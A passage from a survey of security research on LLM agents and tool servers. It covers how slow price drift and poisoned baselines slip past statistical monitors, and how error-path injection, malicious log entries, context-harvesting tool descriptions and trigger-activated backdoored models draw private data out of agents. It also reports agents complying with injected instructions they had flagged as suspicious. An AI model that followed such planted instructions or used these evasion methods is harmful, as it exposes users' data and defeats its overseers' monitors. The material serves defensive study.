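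A 0.5% shift can still do harm. On a $200 booking it is $1, so a server that overcharges by this amount takes $1,000 over a thousand bookings. The shift can also change which option looks cheaper. If one hotel costs $200.00 and another $200.90, taking 0.5% off the second price brings it down to about $199.90. The operator cannot rule out shifts this small by statistics alone, but can reduce the harm by limiting what the agent may do with a tool result.

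Attackers can also exploit the test's reliance on persistent changes. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes attacks that switch on and off so that the sum can fall between false readings. Because real measurements vary at random, the attacker can control the sum only on average and always runs some risk of an alarm. A tool server that falsifies only some of its results works in a similar way.

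#### Where tool data follow rules

The water level in a tank equals the earlier level plus inflow minus outflow, but most tool data, such as hotel prices, follow no such equation. Some account data do. A shareholding equals the earlier holding plus purchases minus sales. In *TradeTrap*, a log of completed trades kept by the operator would have exposed the false report of zero holdings after the first purchase. Bank balances, warehouse stock levels and invoice totals allow similar checks. To check prices, ratings and risk scores, the operator needs a second source.

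### When the detector learns from false data

Many detectors learn what is normal from past data, rather than using a fixed reference, and look for departures from it. An attacker who can influence the training data can teach such a detector to accept later attacks. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this weakness in *Antidote*. They tested ways of poisoning a detector of unusual network traffic and developed a defence. The detector used principal component analysis to summarise many related measurements by a few main patterns.

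A tool server that raises its prices slowly can do the same to a price monitor. Suppose the operator has no second source and uses the average of the server's last three prices as the reference. In the worked example, each new price is then only 0.4% above the reference. This is less than the tolerated 0.5%, so the sum stays at zero however high the price goes. Averaging over a longer period would expose this server, but the reference would also adjust more slowly to genuine price changes and cause more false alarms.

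An independent source does not fully solve the problem if the operator regularly re-estimates the usual gap between that source and the tool server. If the server's prices stay 0.4% too high for a week without triggering an alarm, 0.4% becomes the new normal gap. The server can then add another 0.4% each week, and after ten weeks its prices are about 4% too high, even though each weekly update looks reasonable. The operator can catch this by keeping the first baseline and comparing every later one with it, but will then also have to investigate when two honest sources gradually diverge.

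### Monitors built for language-model agents

Most monitors for language-model agents track the agent's behaviour rather than the numbers it reads. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) does some of both. It applies the cumulative sum test to how surprising an agent's activity is, and it checks that every figure the agent states comes from a tool result. The second check catches invented numbers but would pass a falsified price, because that price did come from a tool.

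Memory greatly helps a monitor detect harm that comes from a sequence of actions. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of safety violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step without memory detected 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. The tests included no attacker, and a false price would not affect any of the three things the monitor tracks.

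The three monitors described next are designed to detect attacks, but none has been tested on tool values that shift gradually. Attackers who know how a monitor works can sometimes weaken it, most easily with claims that nothing else in the session contradicts.

#### Shadow memory

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second memory that the agent cannot read. After each step, a small language model called the memory manager receives the latest action, the tool result and any new user message, then updates a short text about the user's intentions, sensitive data and warning signs. Before the agent's next action, a judge reads this text and approves or blocks the action. The same model, Qwen3-4B, plays both roles after training by trial and error on labelled runs.

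The first test of shadow memory involved users who split a harmful task into harmless-looking tool calls. Shadow memory cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. This took about 7,000 extra tokens per task. A trained judge that read the whole history instead of the short text let 16.7% of attacks through and used 12,900 tokens. The test set was small, with at most 41 attacks and 18 harmless tasks. Without training, the monitor blocked every attack and every harmless task.

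The second test is closer to an attack by a malicious tool server. It used instructions planted in banking and team-chat data, including the multi-step injections from AgentLAB. Those injections had succeeded in 93% to 98% of cases on three models, and shadow memory stopped all of them. The share of harmless tasks completed fell by less than three percentage points. The monitor used 2,900 to 3,500 extra tokens per task, averaged over all five attacks in this test.

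All of these attacks contained instructions, and the researchers did not test falsified data. They also excluded poisoned memories and drifting goals, and no attack lasted more than 24 turns. The judge learned to block actions that do not serve the user's request. Booking the hotel that appears cheapest serves the request, so the judge probably would not block it even if the price were false. The shadow memory could in principle store prices for later comparison, but its training rewarded short notes about security, and it has no outside source to check prices against.

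#### SecMCP

*Quantifying Conversation Drift in MCP via Latent Polytope* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents SecMCP, a monitor that examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. SecMCP first records the activations for 1,000 ordinary queries. It then measures how far the activations for a new input are from these, and a classifier flags suspicious distances. This requires access to the model's activations, which an operator who rents a model through an API normally does not have.

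Shi and colleagues tested SecMCP on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using finance questions, encyclopedia questions and web searches. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Depending on the model and dataset, SecMCP's AUROC was between 0.981 and 0.994 for attempts to extract data, and between 0.966 and 0.999 for attempts to divert the conversation. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers tried five layers of each model and reported the best. They do not report how long the monitor takes to run.

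One test did involve false information. It mixed text from a fake news collection into material the agent would retrieve, and SecMCP scored between 0.915 and 0.997. This is some evidence that a monitor can detect misleading content that contains no explicit command. However, fake news also differs from an ordinary finance question in topic and style, and the monitor may have responded to those differences. Reporting a hotel price as $199 instead of $210 changes neither topic nor style, so the monitor would have no such differences to detect.

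The name "conversation drift" is also somewhat misleading, because SecMCP measures how far one input is from normal inputs and does not add up small distances over a session. An operator could feed its distances into a cumulative sum test, but that would help only if false values produced at least slightly larger distances than true ones. Yang and colleagues' experiment with a corrupted code executor suggests that this may happen when the model can partly check a number itself. It is much less likely for a price the model cannot know.

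#### DriftGuard

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses false information that has already entered an agent's long-term memory. Its monitor estimates which of the memories an agent has just retrieved would mislead it.

To train it, the researchers replayed recorded tasks from the point just before an action, once with the memories unchanged and once with the suspicious content removed from a single memory. They repeated each comparison three times. They recorded that the memory had caused the difference if the agent's next action changed, an attack or rule violation disappeared, or a failed task succeeded. A 7-billion-parameter language model then learned to predict these effects from the task, the history and the memories. In use, it scores each memory without replay, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites memories that score above a threshold.

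With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, DriftGuard found 67%, 73% and 55% of the harmful memories in three benchmarks while wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones. The best alternative, Claude Opus 5 with a few examples in its prompt, found 53%, 56% and 40%. Because only about 4% of memories in the hardest benchmark were harmful, roughly four out of five memories flagged there would be harmless at this setting. The rewriting step is meant to preserve their useful content.

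The next table gives results for one of the benchmarks used to test the full defence, in per cent.

| Attack on the memory | Attack success without defence | With DriftGuard | Task success without defence | With DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | 46.7 | 5.3 | 47.7 | 77.3 |
| Forged records of past tasks | 48.3 | 4.2 | 38.3 | 75.1 |
| Instructions that stay dormant until a trigger | 77.4 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 56.1 |

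On the two other benchmarks, attack success fell from 20–36% to 5–6%. DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens per task, compared with 6.19 seconds and 2,603 tokens for the fastest competing defence. Most of the added time went into rewriting memories. These figures exclude the replays needed for training.

The forged records are the closest example here to falsified data, because they influence the agent through a false account of the past. But the attackers planted finished records in the memory, and no test let an agent form its own false memories from slowly shifting tool results. Such memories might be harder to find. In the earlier factory example, if only one of the agent's notes falsely claims that supplier A is more reliable, removing it may change the next order, and DriftGuard could learn to flag it. If months of notes repeat the claim, removing any one of them leaves the order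 unchanged. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their training method examines memories one at a time and does not capture their combined effect.

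## How error messages steer an agent

An agent reads an error message to decide what to do next, whereas it reads most other tool results for facts. MCP's handling of execution errors relies on this. In error-path injection, an attacker exploits it by putting an indirect prompt injection in a tool's error message instead of in a successful result, so the agent receives a false fix just when it is looking for a real one.

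Suppose a user asks an agent to find a contract in a document store, and an attacker runs the store's tool server.

1. The agent calls the search tool, and the server reports a failure, real or invented.
2. The message gives a cause that the agent cannot check, such as an expired session, and a condition for recovery.
3. The agent meets the condition. It may add data to its next call, or use another tool that it already has permission to use, such as email.
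4. The server returns the contract. The user gets what they asked for, and the record shows an error followed by a successful retry, which is also common with honest servers.

Early research on tool poisoning focused on tool descriptions. In *Poison everywhere*, Kosman (2025) called that focus dangerously narrow and extended the attack to the rest of a tool's schema. Tests aimed specifically at error messages came later.

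### How closely agents follow honest errors

Instructions are normal in error messages. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 messages from 150 widely used MCP servers, and 949 included a next step for the caller. So did 128 of the 209 messages about credentials, permissions and rate limits. Many of these steps would look suspicious elsewhere. Of the 67 steps in credential errors, 62 were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or do something on a web page. A filter that blocked every error containing an instruction would block nearly a third of the 3,001 messages.

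Xu and Wu then tested how such steps affect five OpenAI models. They replayed benchmark tasks up to a tool call, made the call fail, and continued from the same point with different error texts. They used 24 scenarios for each of seven kinds of failure. The agents could call the tools provided but had no terminal or browser. The table shows the average percentage of tasks the agents still completed for four of the seven kinds of failure.

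| Failure | Cause only | With a specific, correct next step | With a step the agent could not carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 79 | 82 | 81 |
| Expired credentials | 82 | 84 | 45 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| Rate limit reached | 5 | 88 | 8 |

The wording of an error message hardly mattered when the mistake was in the agent's call, because the agent could see it there, but it mattered much more when the cause was visible only on the server. An attacker therefore has good reason to report an expired session or a missing permission rather than a badly formed argument.

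In the missing-permission cases, agents recovered only by logging in again with credentials from earlier in the conversation. They did so in 53% of trials when the error message named the login tool, but never when it gave only the cause. Genuine error messages therefore led agents to resubmit a password, and a malicious server could request the same thing.

An error message can also stop an agent from working. GPT-6 Astra recovered from expired credentials in 75% of trials when the message gave only the cause. When the message also included a terminal command, the rate fell to 6%, although the agent still had a working login tool. In 48 of the 68 failed trials, the agent's final message left the user to fix the problem, for example by asking them to sign in. A malicious server might use this to get the agent to pass a request to the user in its own words.

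The terminal command reduced recovery by 18 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 69 for GPT-6 Astra. Xu and Wu link the larger drop to statements from OpenAI and Anthropic that their newest models give more weight to written instructions. When a small model deleted the command before the agent read the error message, average recovery returned to 82%. The experiment included no harmful requests, so it shows how strongly error text steers current models but not whether they would disclose private data.

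The way an application presents an error also affects what the agent does next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that adding guidance to an error improved the next action of five of the six models tested. Delivering the error as a note instead of a tool message also helped five of the six.

### VATS: one malicious tool and four models

In *VATS*, Patel and Pai (2026) tested error-path injection directly. They gave an agent five tools, including a malicious one for searching code. The system prompt left the agent to use its own judgement after a failed call. The attacker wanted to make the agent email information about the user's files to an outside address.

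For comparison, three messages placed a request of this kind in a successful search result. The first error message presented the request as something to do before retrying. Patel and Pai then produced variants of that message over several generations, keeping the three most successful each time. Most changes altered one property, such as the type of error, the signs of official authority, the urgency or the position of the request in the message. For the other changes, a language model reworded the text.

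The table gives the percentage of messages with which each model complied.

| Model | Request in a successful result | First error message | All error variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 100 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | 100 | 67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67 | 0 | 65 |
| Mean | 16.7 | 50 | 46 |

After one round of changes, every model had complied with at least one error message. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder never flagged the instruction as suspicious when they complied. GPT-5.5 complied least often, but in four of the nine cases where it did, it flagged the instruction and carried it out anyway. The models abandoned the user's task in 80% of the successful attacks, so a user would often have noticed something was wrong.

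The same messages failed against two products built on models from the test: Gemini CLI, which ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI Codex, which ran GPT-5.5. Both flagged the request as attempted exfiltration. Patel and Pai credit the products' safeguards, including project instruction files and approval rules for commands. They also note that both products had their own search function, so the agents could finish the task without the failed tool. An agent that can reach a database only through the malicious server has no such alternative. The attackers did not breed new variants against the products, and such variants might have been more successful.

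### Do errors carry implicit authority?

Patel and Pai propose that errors have "implicit authority". On this view, an error shifts the model into corrective reasoning, in which it is less sceptical of instructions. The *VATS* abstract states that error-path injection succeeds three times as often as ordinary indirect prompt injection.

That threefold increase comes from very few trials. The published scores fit a single run per message, which would mean 2 successes in 12 trials for the ordinary injections and 2 in 4 for the first error message. If errors made no difference and the trials were independent, chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large about one time in four. Results also varied by model. The first error message worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 but failed on the other two, and Qwen3-Coder complied more with the ordinary injections, contrary to the hypothesis.

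The fact that at least one variant succeeded on every model is weak evidence too. Each model faced about 40 error messages but only three ordinary injections, which the researchers did not improve. Suppose each of the 40 messages had only the 16.7% chance of success measured for ordinary injections. The probability that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.167)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.999

The best variant would therefore almost certainly get a perfect score even if errors had no special effect. The averages across all variants are more informative, although the search probably raised these averages by building on successful messages.

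The two kinds of message may also have differed in content. In the published examples, the ordinary injection asks for the search results, while the error asks for a list of files and makes this a condition for retrying. That condition gives the agent a reason to comply and may be what makes errors effective, but the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the error format.

Patel and Pai looked for a mechanism in the written reasoning of GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 15 pairs of runs for each model. GLM-5.1 treated the request as a required step in 53% of the runs with a structured error message and in none of the runs with plain text. However, the plain-text runs they quote also concern errors, so this appears to compare two error formats rather than errors with successes. They call the idea of a separate reasoning mode speculative and say that confirming it would require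 studying the models' internal workings.

One variant worked on all four models. It placed the request between the description of the error and a closing promise of automatic recovery once the agent complied. The variant therefore changed more than the request's position.

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how the position of planted text affects agents when its content stays the same. They tested agents on coding, tool use and office work, with 36 places where an attacker could plant text. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a documentation file as when it was in a code or data file. This supports the idea that agents trust some parts of their surroundings more than others, but the pattern varied between agents. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to write attacks, they initially fixed the position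 at the end of the text rather than the middle.

In a larger comparison, MCP Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models. On average, false errors succeeded in 39.2% of cases, compared with 20.0% for instructions in retrieved text and 45.7% for tool results that impersonated the user. False errors succeeded more often than impersonation on only four models. The success rate of false errors ranged from 1.3% on GPT-5 to 85.3% on DeepSeek-V3.1, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice between these two attacks.

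A malicious tool server can also use poisoned tool descriptions to prepare the agent for a false error. The attack succeeded in 20.2% of cases with the descriptions alone and in 52.9% when they were combined with false errors. On GPT-5, however, adding the errors barely raised the success rate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. GPT-5 is a clear exception for false error messages. It rarely obeyed them and completed 84% of user tasks under attack.

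### VIGIL and other runtime feedback

*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called SIREN that separates false errors from other instructions in tool results. It has 150 cases of false errors, 272 cases of other runtime feedback, and 949 ordinary injections in content such as emails. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with and without a classifier trained to recognise injected instructions.

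| Location of the instruction | Qwen3-max, no defence | Qwen3-max, classifier | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content the tool fetched | 38.9 | 8.1 | 16.7 | 1.5 |
| Error message | 67.3 | 32.7 | 48.7 | 28.7 |
| Other runtime feedback | 75.4 | 7.7 | 56.6 | 9.9 |

Without a defence, false errors were less effective at steering both models than the other runtime feedback. This counts against the idea that errors are uniquely persuasive, but the comparison is imperfect because many of the other messages resembled errors. They described a made-up system emergency and demanded a fix.

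In both SIREN and MCP Security Bench, agents were more likely to obey a message that seemed to come from the tool itself than one in material the tool had fetched. Agents may therefore obey error messages because they seem to come from the tool rather than because they report a failure. A better test would put the same request in the same tool's results, change only whether the call appeared to fail, and repeat each condition many times. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test or a replication of VATS on newer models.

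False errors did get past the classifier more often than the other runtime attacks. It stopped most of the others, but only about half of the error attacks that succeeded without it. This may be because a demand for a corrective step looks normal in an error message, as the survey by Xu and Wu suggests.

Lin and colleagues propose VIGIL, a defence that lets the agent look for remedies but checks each one before the agent acts on it.

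1. A language model reads only the user's request and writes an outline of the task and a set of limits. For a travel booking, one limit might be that payments may go only to merchants.
2. Another prompt rewrites tool descriptions and results to remove commands and false urgency.
3. The agent considers several possible next actions without carrying them out.
4. A verifier rejects any action that breaks the limits or does not help with the user's request. The agent then tries another route.

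VIGIL cut the success rate of false-error attacks to 3.3% on Qwen3-max and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. CaMeL, a stricter defence, makes the agent set its plan in advance and keep to it. CaMeL stopped every false-error attack, but the agent completed the user's task in only 2.0% and 1.3% of those cases, because it could not change its plan when a tool failed.

With no defence, the agents completed the task and resisted the attack in 13.3% and 8.7% of cases. VIGIL raised these rates to 14.7% and 12.7%, but most tasks still failed. A false error can therefore block the work even if the agent ignores the instruction. When there was no attack, VIGIL lowered task completion from 65.3% to 40.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 79.6% to 74.5% on Qwen3-max.

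### Errors recorded in application logs

An attacker can exploit an agent's search for a fix without controlling a tool server. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults. Applications often log the input that caused an error, so an ordinary user can put text in the log by submitting input that makes the application fail. The log tool then works correctly and returns the attacker's false repair instructions in a successful result.

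Shah wrote 32 attacks and 10 harmless log entries and ran each five times on eight models. The test system intercepted the agents' commands, so none of them took effect. In the main condition, the prompt allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. A second version of the prompt told it to report its findings without fixing anything.

| Model | Ran the injected command (%) | Ran it when told not to make fixes (%) | Main trials in which it detected the injection (of 160) |
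|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 30.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 1.9 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 0.0 | 15 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 0.6 | 14 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 0.0 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 115 |

In the main condition, six of the eight models ran injected commands that would have given the attacker control over code on the machine, while the two Claude models never did. Plainly instructing the models not to make fixes protected most of them almost completely, but it also removes the reason for using an agent that repairs faults.

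Some agents treated the log as an authority. Devstral 2 made one harmful change to access rights in all five trials, and justified it by saying that the log documented it as the solution. In five trials of each, GPT-4o always resisted an openly suspicious instruction but always obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure.

Detecting an attack did not always prevent harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one instruction as suspicious and removed the outside address from it, but still changed a production setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran an injected command, but in 31 of 160 trials it ran other commands that the test classed as dangerous. The test classified commands using simple text patterns, so some of them may have been reasonable.

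Agents sometimes run dangerous commands even without an attacker. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 44% of trials with harmless log entries, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%. Some of these entries described repairs already completed. Llama's 86.2% therefore partly reflects a general tendency to carry out any repair it reads about.

The log format also hid the attacks from filters. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI each detected one of the 32 attacks, and Google's Model Armor detected none. The filters detected the same instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log. Shah did not test the instructions in other kinds of tool results, such as emails, so the experiment does not show whether agents obey logs more readily.

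### A tool that offers to explain errors

An attacker can also wait for somebody else's tool to fail. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines malicious tools that developers add to an agent alongside honest ones. One such tool offers to explain error messages. When another tool fails, the agent calls the malicious tool without being told to and gives it the information needed to diagnose the problem.

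According to an earlier version of the work, the tool Li and colleagues built used a language model to produce a real explanation of the error, so the agent got the help it had called the tool for. The tool also collected data such as the user's request, the system prompt or information the failed tool had returned. Agents often called it even when the original error was easy to understand.

Like MCP servers, tools in these frameworks cannot read one another's results directly, so the malicious tool defines an argument for the target data and the agent fills it in. The argument can have a vague name and a description that presents the data as necessary. It seems reasonable for a tool that explains errors to request the failed call and its context, so an excessive request is hard to recognise.

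Li and colleagues tested 66 real tools from two popular collections, LangChain and LlamaIndex, to see whether a malicious tool could get the agent to call it just before or after each one. This worked for 50 tools, and the malicious tool obtained related data for 48. A tool counted as vulnerable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. The figures combine several methods, including tools that offered to prepare or validate another tool's input, so they do not measure the error-explaining tool separately.

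This attack can work even when the failed tool is not malicious and its error message is accurate and contains no instructions, so a defence that inspects only error messages would not detect it.

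## How data leak through errors and other small signals

A malicious tool server receives the arguments of every call made to it, so it doesn't need errors to read the data the agent has already put in them. Errors matter in three situations. A false error can lead the agent to send more data than the task needs. A non-malicious server can put a secret into an error message that then spreads to logs or other tools. And someone who can't read any of the data may still be able to see whether a call failed.

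### Who can see what

A remote tool server normally receives only what the agent writes into its calls. A tool that runs on the user's own machine can read more, because it inherits the agent's access to files. According to *MalTool*, a study of malicious tool code by Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), these files may include stored memories and passwords.

| Observer | What they normally see | What a failure can add |
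|---|---|---|
| Malicious remote server | Arguments and timing of calls to that server | Extra data in the agent's next call |
| Malicious tool on the user's machine | The same, plus files the agent can read | Data that exist only in the conversation |
| Another tool server | Calls made to that server | A secret the agent copies from an error, or the absence of an expected call |
| Person who reads the logs | Whatever the application records | Secrets in the error text |
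| Outsider who sees only traffic or counts | Whether and when calls happen | Whether a step failed, if failure changes what the agent does next |

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the private data an agent uses in its work (internal exposure) from the part an observer can recover (external leakage). An agent might read ten medical records to answer a question and leak none of them, or leak one through a tool argument. In the paper's tests, agents' memories leaked almost completely, while retrieved documents leaked often but only in part. Leaks through tools depended heavily on which outputs the attacker could see. The tests also showed that counting only exact copies underestimates leakage. This matters especially for errors, because a pattern of failures can reveal a secret without containing any of its text.

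### Secrets in careless errors

Error messages leaked sensitive information long before AI agents existed. MITRE's *CWE-209*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers this problem. The classic example comes from SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters text that a program passes to its database as part of a command. The first attempt may fail, but the error can display the malformed command, which reveals how the program builds its queries and sometimes includes a password. The attacker uses this information to improve the next attempt.

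In an agent system, a careless error can travel further. PolicyLayer's *Credential leak via error messages*, a page by a company that sells security software for MCP, describes the steps:

1. A tool calls an outside service, such as a payment provider, using a secret key.
2. The call fails, and the service or a software library returns an error that repeats the key.
3. The tool server passes the whole error to the client without removing anything.
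4. The client adds the error to the model's context.
5. The key ends up in the conversation history and in any software that records it. The agent may also repeat the key in its answer.

No attacker is needed up to this point, but the key is now in the same context as results from every other server, and a malicious server could try to get the agent to pass on the key. The error-explaining tool built by Li and colleagues would be well placed to do this, because agents gave it information about other tools' failures.

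Microsoft's *MCP01*, a guide to the same risk, gives the example of a developer who writes the password for a customer database directly into a server's code to test quickly. In the example, the password leaks when the developer publishes the code, but a database error that repeated the connection settings would leak it too.

OWASP, a software security foundation, puts exposed secrets first in its draft list of the ten main MCP risks. It warns that attackers may retrieve credentials from model memory, protocol logs or debug traces. The tenth risk is over-sharing, in which data from one task, user or agent become visible to another. The two risks can combine if several users share an agent's memory, since a password from one user's failed call could then appear in another user's session.

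There is little evidence of actual harm. PolicyLayer reported in April 2026 that it had found no named public case of an MCP error carrying a working key into an agent's context and then into a public transcript. This admission is fairly credible because the company has a commercial reason to stress the danger. PolicyLayer also cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, 53% of which relied on long-lived fixed credentials. A key leaked from one of those servers would keep working until somebody replaced it.

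MITRE advises developers to include only the details the intended reader needs in error messages and to keep passwords out of logs. Agents often need error messages that give a specific next step, but a server can provide that step without including the key, the database address or the failed command.

### Failures that draw out more context

A malicious server can also use failures to collect data it could not otherwise see. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel near the hospital where she will have an operation, and an attacker runs the booking server.

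1. The agent sends the city and the dates.
2. The server reports that the search area is too large, and the agent adds the name of the hospital.
3. The server reports that it can't choose a suitable room without knowing the purpose of the stay, and the agent adds the operation.
4. The server returns a normal list of hotels.

An honest server might ask for any one of these details, so a user who approves each call separately sees one more reasonable detail each time. The booking goes through, and the attacker learns about an operation that the first call did not reveal.

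Nobody appears to have measured how much context agents add after repeated failures. The closest result comes from a test by Xu and Wu in which honest errors led agents to resubmit a password, but that test covered only one failure and one kind of data.

#### ContextLeak: asking for context before the first call

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) studied how readily agents copy their context into a tool call. The attack used the tool's name and description rather than errors. The description presented the extra data as necessary for the tool to work correctly.

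The researchers trained a language model to write these descriptions. They tested each candidate on a simulated user with a prompt, a short conversation and a few benign tools. A candidate scored zero if the agent ignored the malicious tool, and between one and two points if the agent chose it, depending on how closely the arguments matched the target data. The training used 800 simulated users and an agent running Qwen-3-8B.

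The next table shows how often agents chose the tool in separate tests. "Match" is how closely the arguments match the real data, from 0 to 1, where 1 is an exact copy. This score covers only cases where the agent chose the tool.

| Agent's model | User's prompt: tool chosen (%) | Match | Conversation: tool chosen (%) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 92 | 0.99 | 89 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 82 | 1.00 | 77 | 0.83 |
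| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 0.98 | 65 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81 | 0.91 | 65 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71 | 0.95 | 67 | 0.91 |

The main obstacle was getting the agent to choose the tool. Once it did, it usually copied nearly everything. The agent has already called any server that returns an error, so a demand for context in the error might work well. But the experiment doesn't show whether agents copy data as readily after a failure as before a first call.

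The attack was weaker against a finished product. In Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent chose the malicious tool from a set of 20 in 22 of 100 cases, and the match in those cases was 0.77. The attacker had trained only against an open model, so training against Claude Code might have raised the rate.

Four detectors, including one made for MCP, missed between 97% and 100% of 200 malicious descriptions. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of openly malicious instructions in the descriptions. An error message with a request for one more detail would be hard to detect for the same reason, and honest error messages often contain such requests.

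#### Backdoored agents: collecting data over several turns

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (April 2026), Zhang and Pei examined leaks that build up over a conversation. Their attacker is stronger than a malicious tool server because the attacker also supplies the model. The user downloads an open model that the attacker has trained to behave normally until certain subject words appear together in a question. The agent then looks up the user's stored details and sends them to the attacker's server in a request that looks like an ordinary search. This attack did not use errors either.

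The researchers trained three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters for three groups of users (video streamers, people caring for dementia patients, and students of AI). Questions that contained the trigger words set off the hidden behaviour 94.3% to 98.8% of the time. With triggers of two or more words, at most 0.3% of ordinary questions set it off. Scores on a standard chat test fell by less than 1%, so a user who compared models on such a test would have little reason to suspect it.

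The attacker's server could also steer the conversation towards details the attacker still lacked. A search result containing an open request for the user's internet provider and location got past a ranking step and a security filter in 27.1% or 40.3% of cases, depending on the filter. When the result only stated that connection speed varies by provider and region, the rates were 81.2% and 86.7%. The agent could then ask the user for their provider and region as part of its normal help.

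Zhang and Pei estimated the total leak over several turns by multiplying the activation rate by the delivery rate and assuming that each successful turn revealed two of ten personal details. They calculated that an attacker would obtain about 7.8 details in five turns if the user always cooperated, and 2.6 if there was an even chance at each turn that the conversation continued usefully. Their formula does not reproduce these numbers. For a fully cooperative user, it gives between 5.2 and 6.5 details, depending on the delivery rate used. The experiment establishes that the hidden behaviour starts reliably, but it provides little evidence of how much people would disclose, because no real users took part.

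### Failures that depend on a secret

A failure can reveal data even when neither the call nor the error contains any. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) discuss this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduced CaMeL, the fixed-plan defence mentioned in the previous section. CaMeL runs the agent's plan as a program, so if one step fails, an exception (a signal that interrupts a program) can stop later steps.

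Suppose a program reads a private payslip, converts the bonus field to a number and then requests a public exchange rate from a server. If the field is empty, the conversion fails and the program stops before sending the request. The server's operator, who knows the program's plan, can infer from the missing request that the user received no bonus, even though the server never received the payslip and the request would have been identical for every user.

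This is a side channel, since nobody has to send the information deliberately. An attacker who can influence the plan or the private data might turn it into a covert channel by making a step fail only when a chosen bit of the secret is 1. Fraser's file-locking example in Lampson's paper is similar, with one program causing another's failures.

The attack works only if a step fails for some private values and succeeds for others, and the observer can see something that depends on the outcome. An agent that responds to a failure by trying another tool also reveals the outcome, because whoever runs the second server learns from the call that the first attempt failed.

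Differently worded errors can have the same effect, as with the customer lookup tool described earlier. MITRE lists a real case in which anyone could find out whether a user name existed on a blogging system by requesting a nonexistent blog and reading the error.

Attackers have recovered long secrets from such small signals before. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt a message protected by a common form of RSA encryption by sending a server about a million altered versions of it and noting which ones the server rejected as badly formatted. In 2002, Serge Vaudenay described a related attack on another widely used form of encryption. It needed about 128 attempts on average to recover each byte of a message. In both attacks, the server revealed only whether the format was valid, and the attacker used each response to choose the next message to send.

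### How much a failure can reveal

Information theory gives an upper limit on these leaks. If an observer can distinguish *k* outcomes of a call, the call reveals at most

log₂ *k* bits

Leaking a secret of *b* bits therefore takes at least *b* ÷ log₂ *k* calls, rounded up. The table shows this minimum for a secret of 128 bits, a common length for encryption keys.

| What the observer can distinguish | Bits per call | Calls needed |
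|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 1 | 128 |
| Four error codes | 2 | 64 |
| Eight error codes | 3 | 43 |
| Sixteen error codes | 4 | 32 |

Real failures also have innocent causes, such as a lost connection. If a fraction *p* of success-or-failure signals flips at random, the capacity of each signal falls to

*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Random failures slow the leak but don't stop it. With *p* = 0.1, *C* is about 0.53 bits, and the minimum for a 128-bit secret rises from 128 calls to about 241. Getting close to this minimum requires an efficient error-correcting code. More simply, the sender could repeat each bit seven times and let the receiver take the majority. That would take 896 calls, and all 128 bits would arrive correctly about 70% of the time.

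Side channels usually reveal less than the limit, because the outcomes are not equally likely. Vaudenay's attack needed about 128 answers to obtain eight bits, or one sixteenth of a bit per answer, because almost every answer was "invalid".

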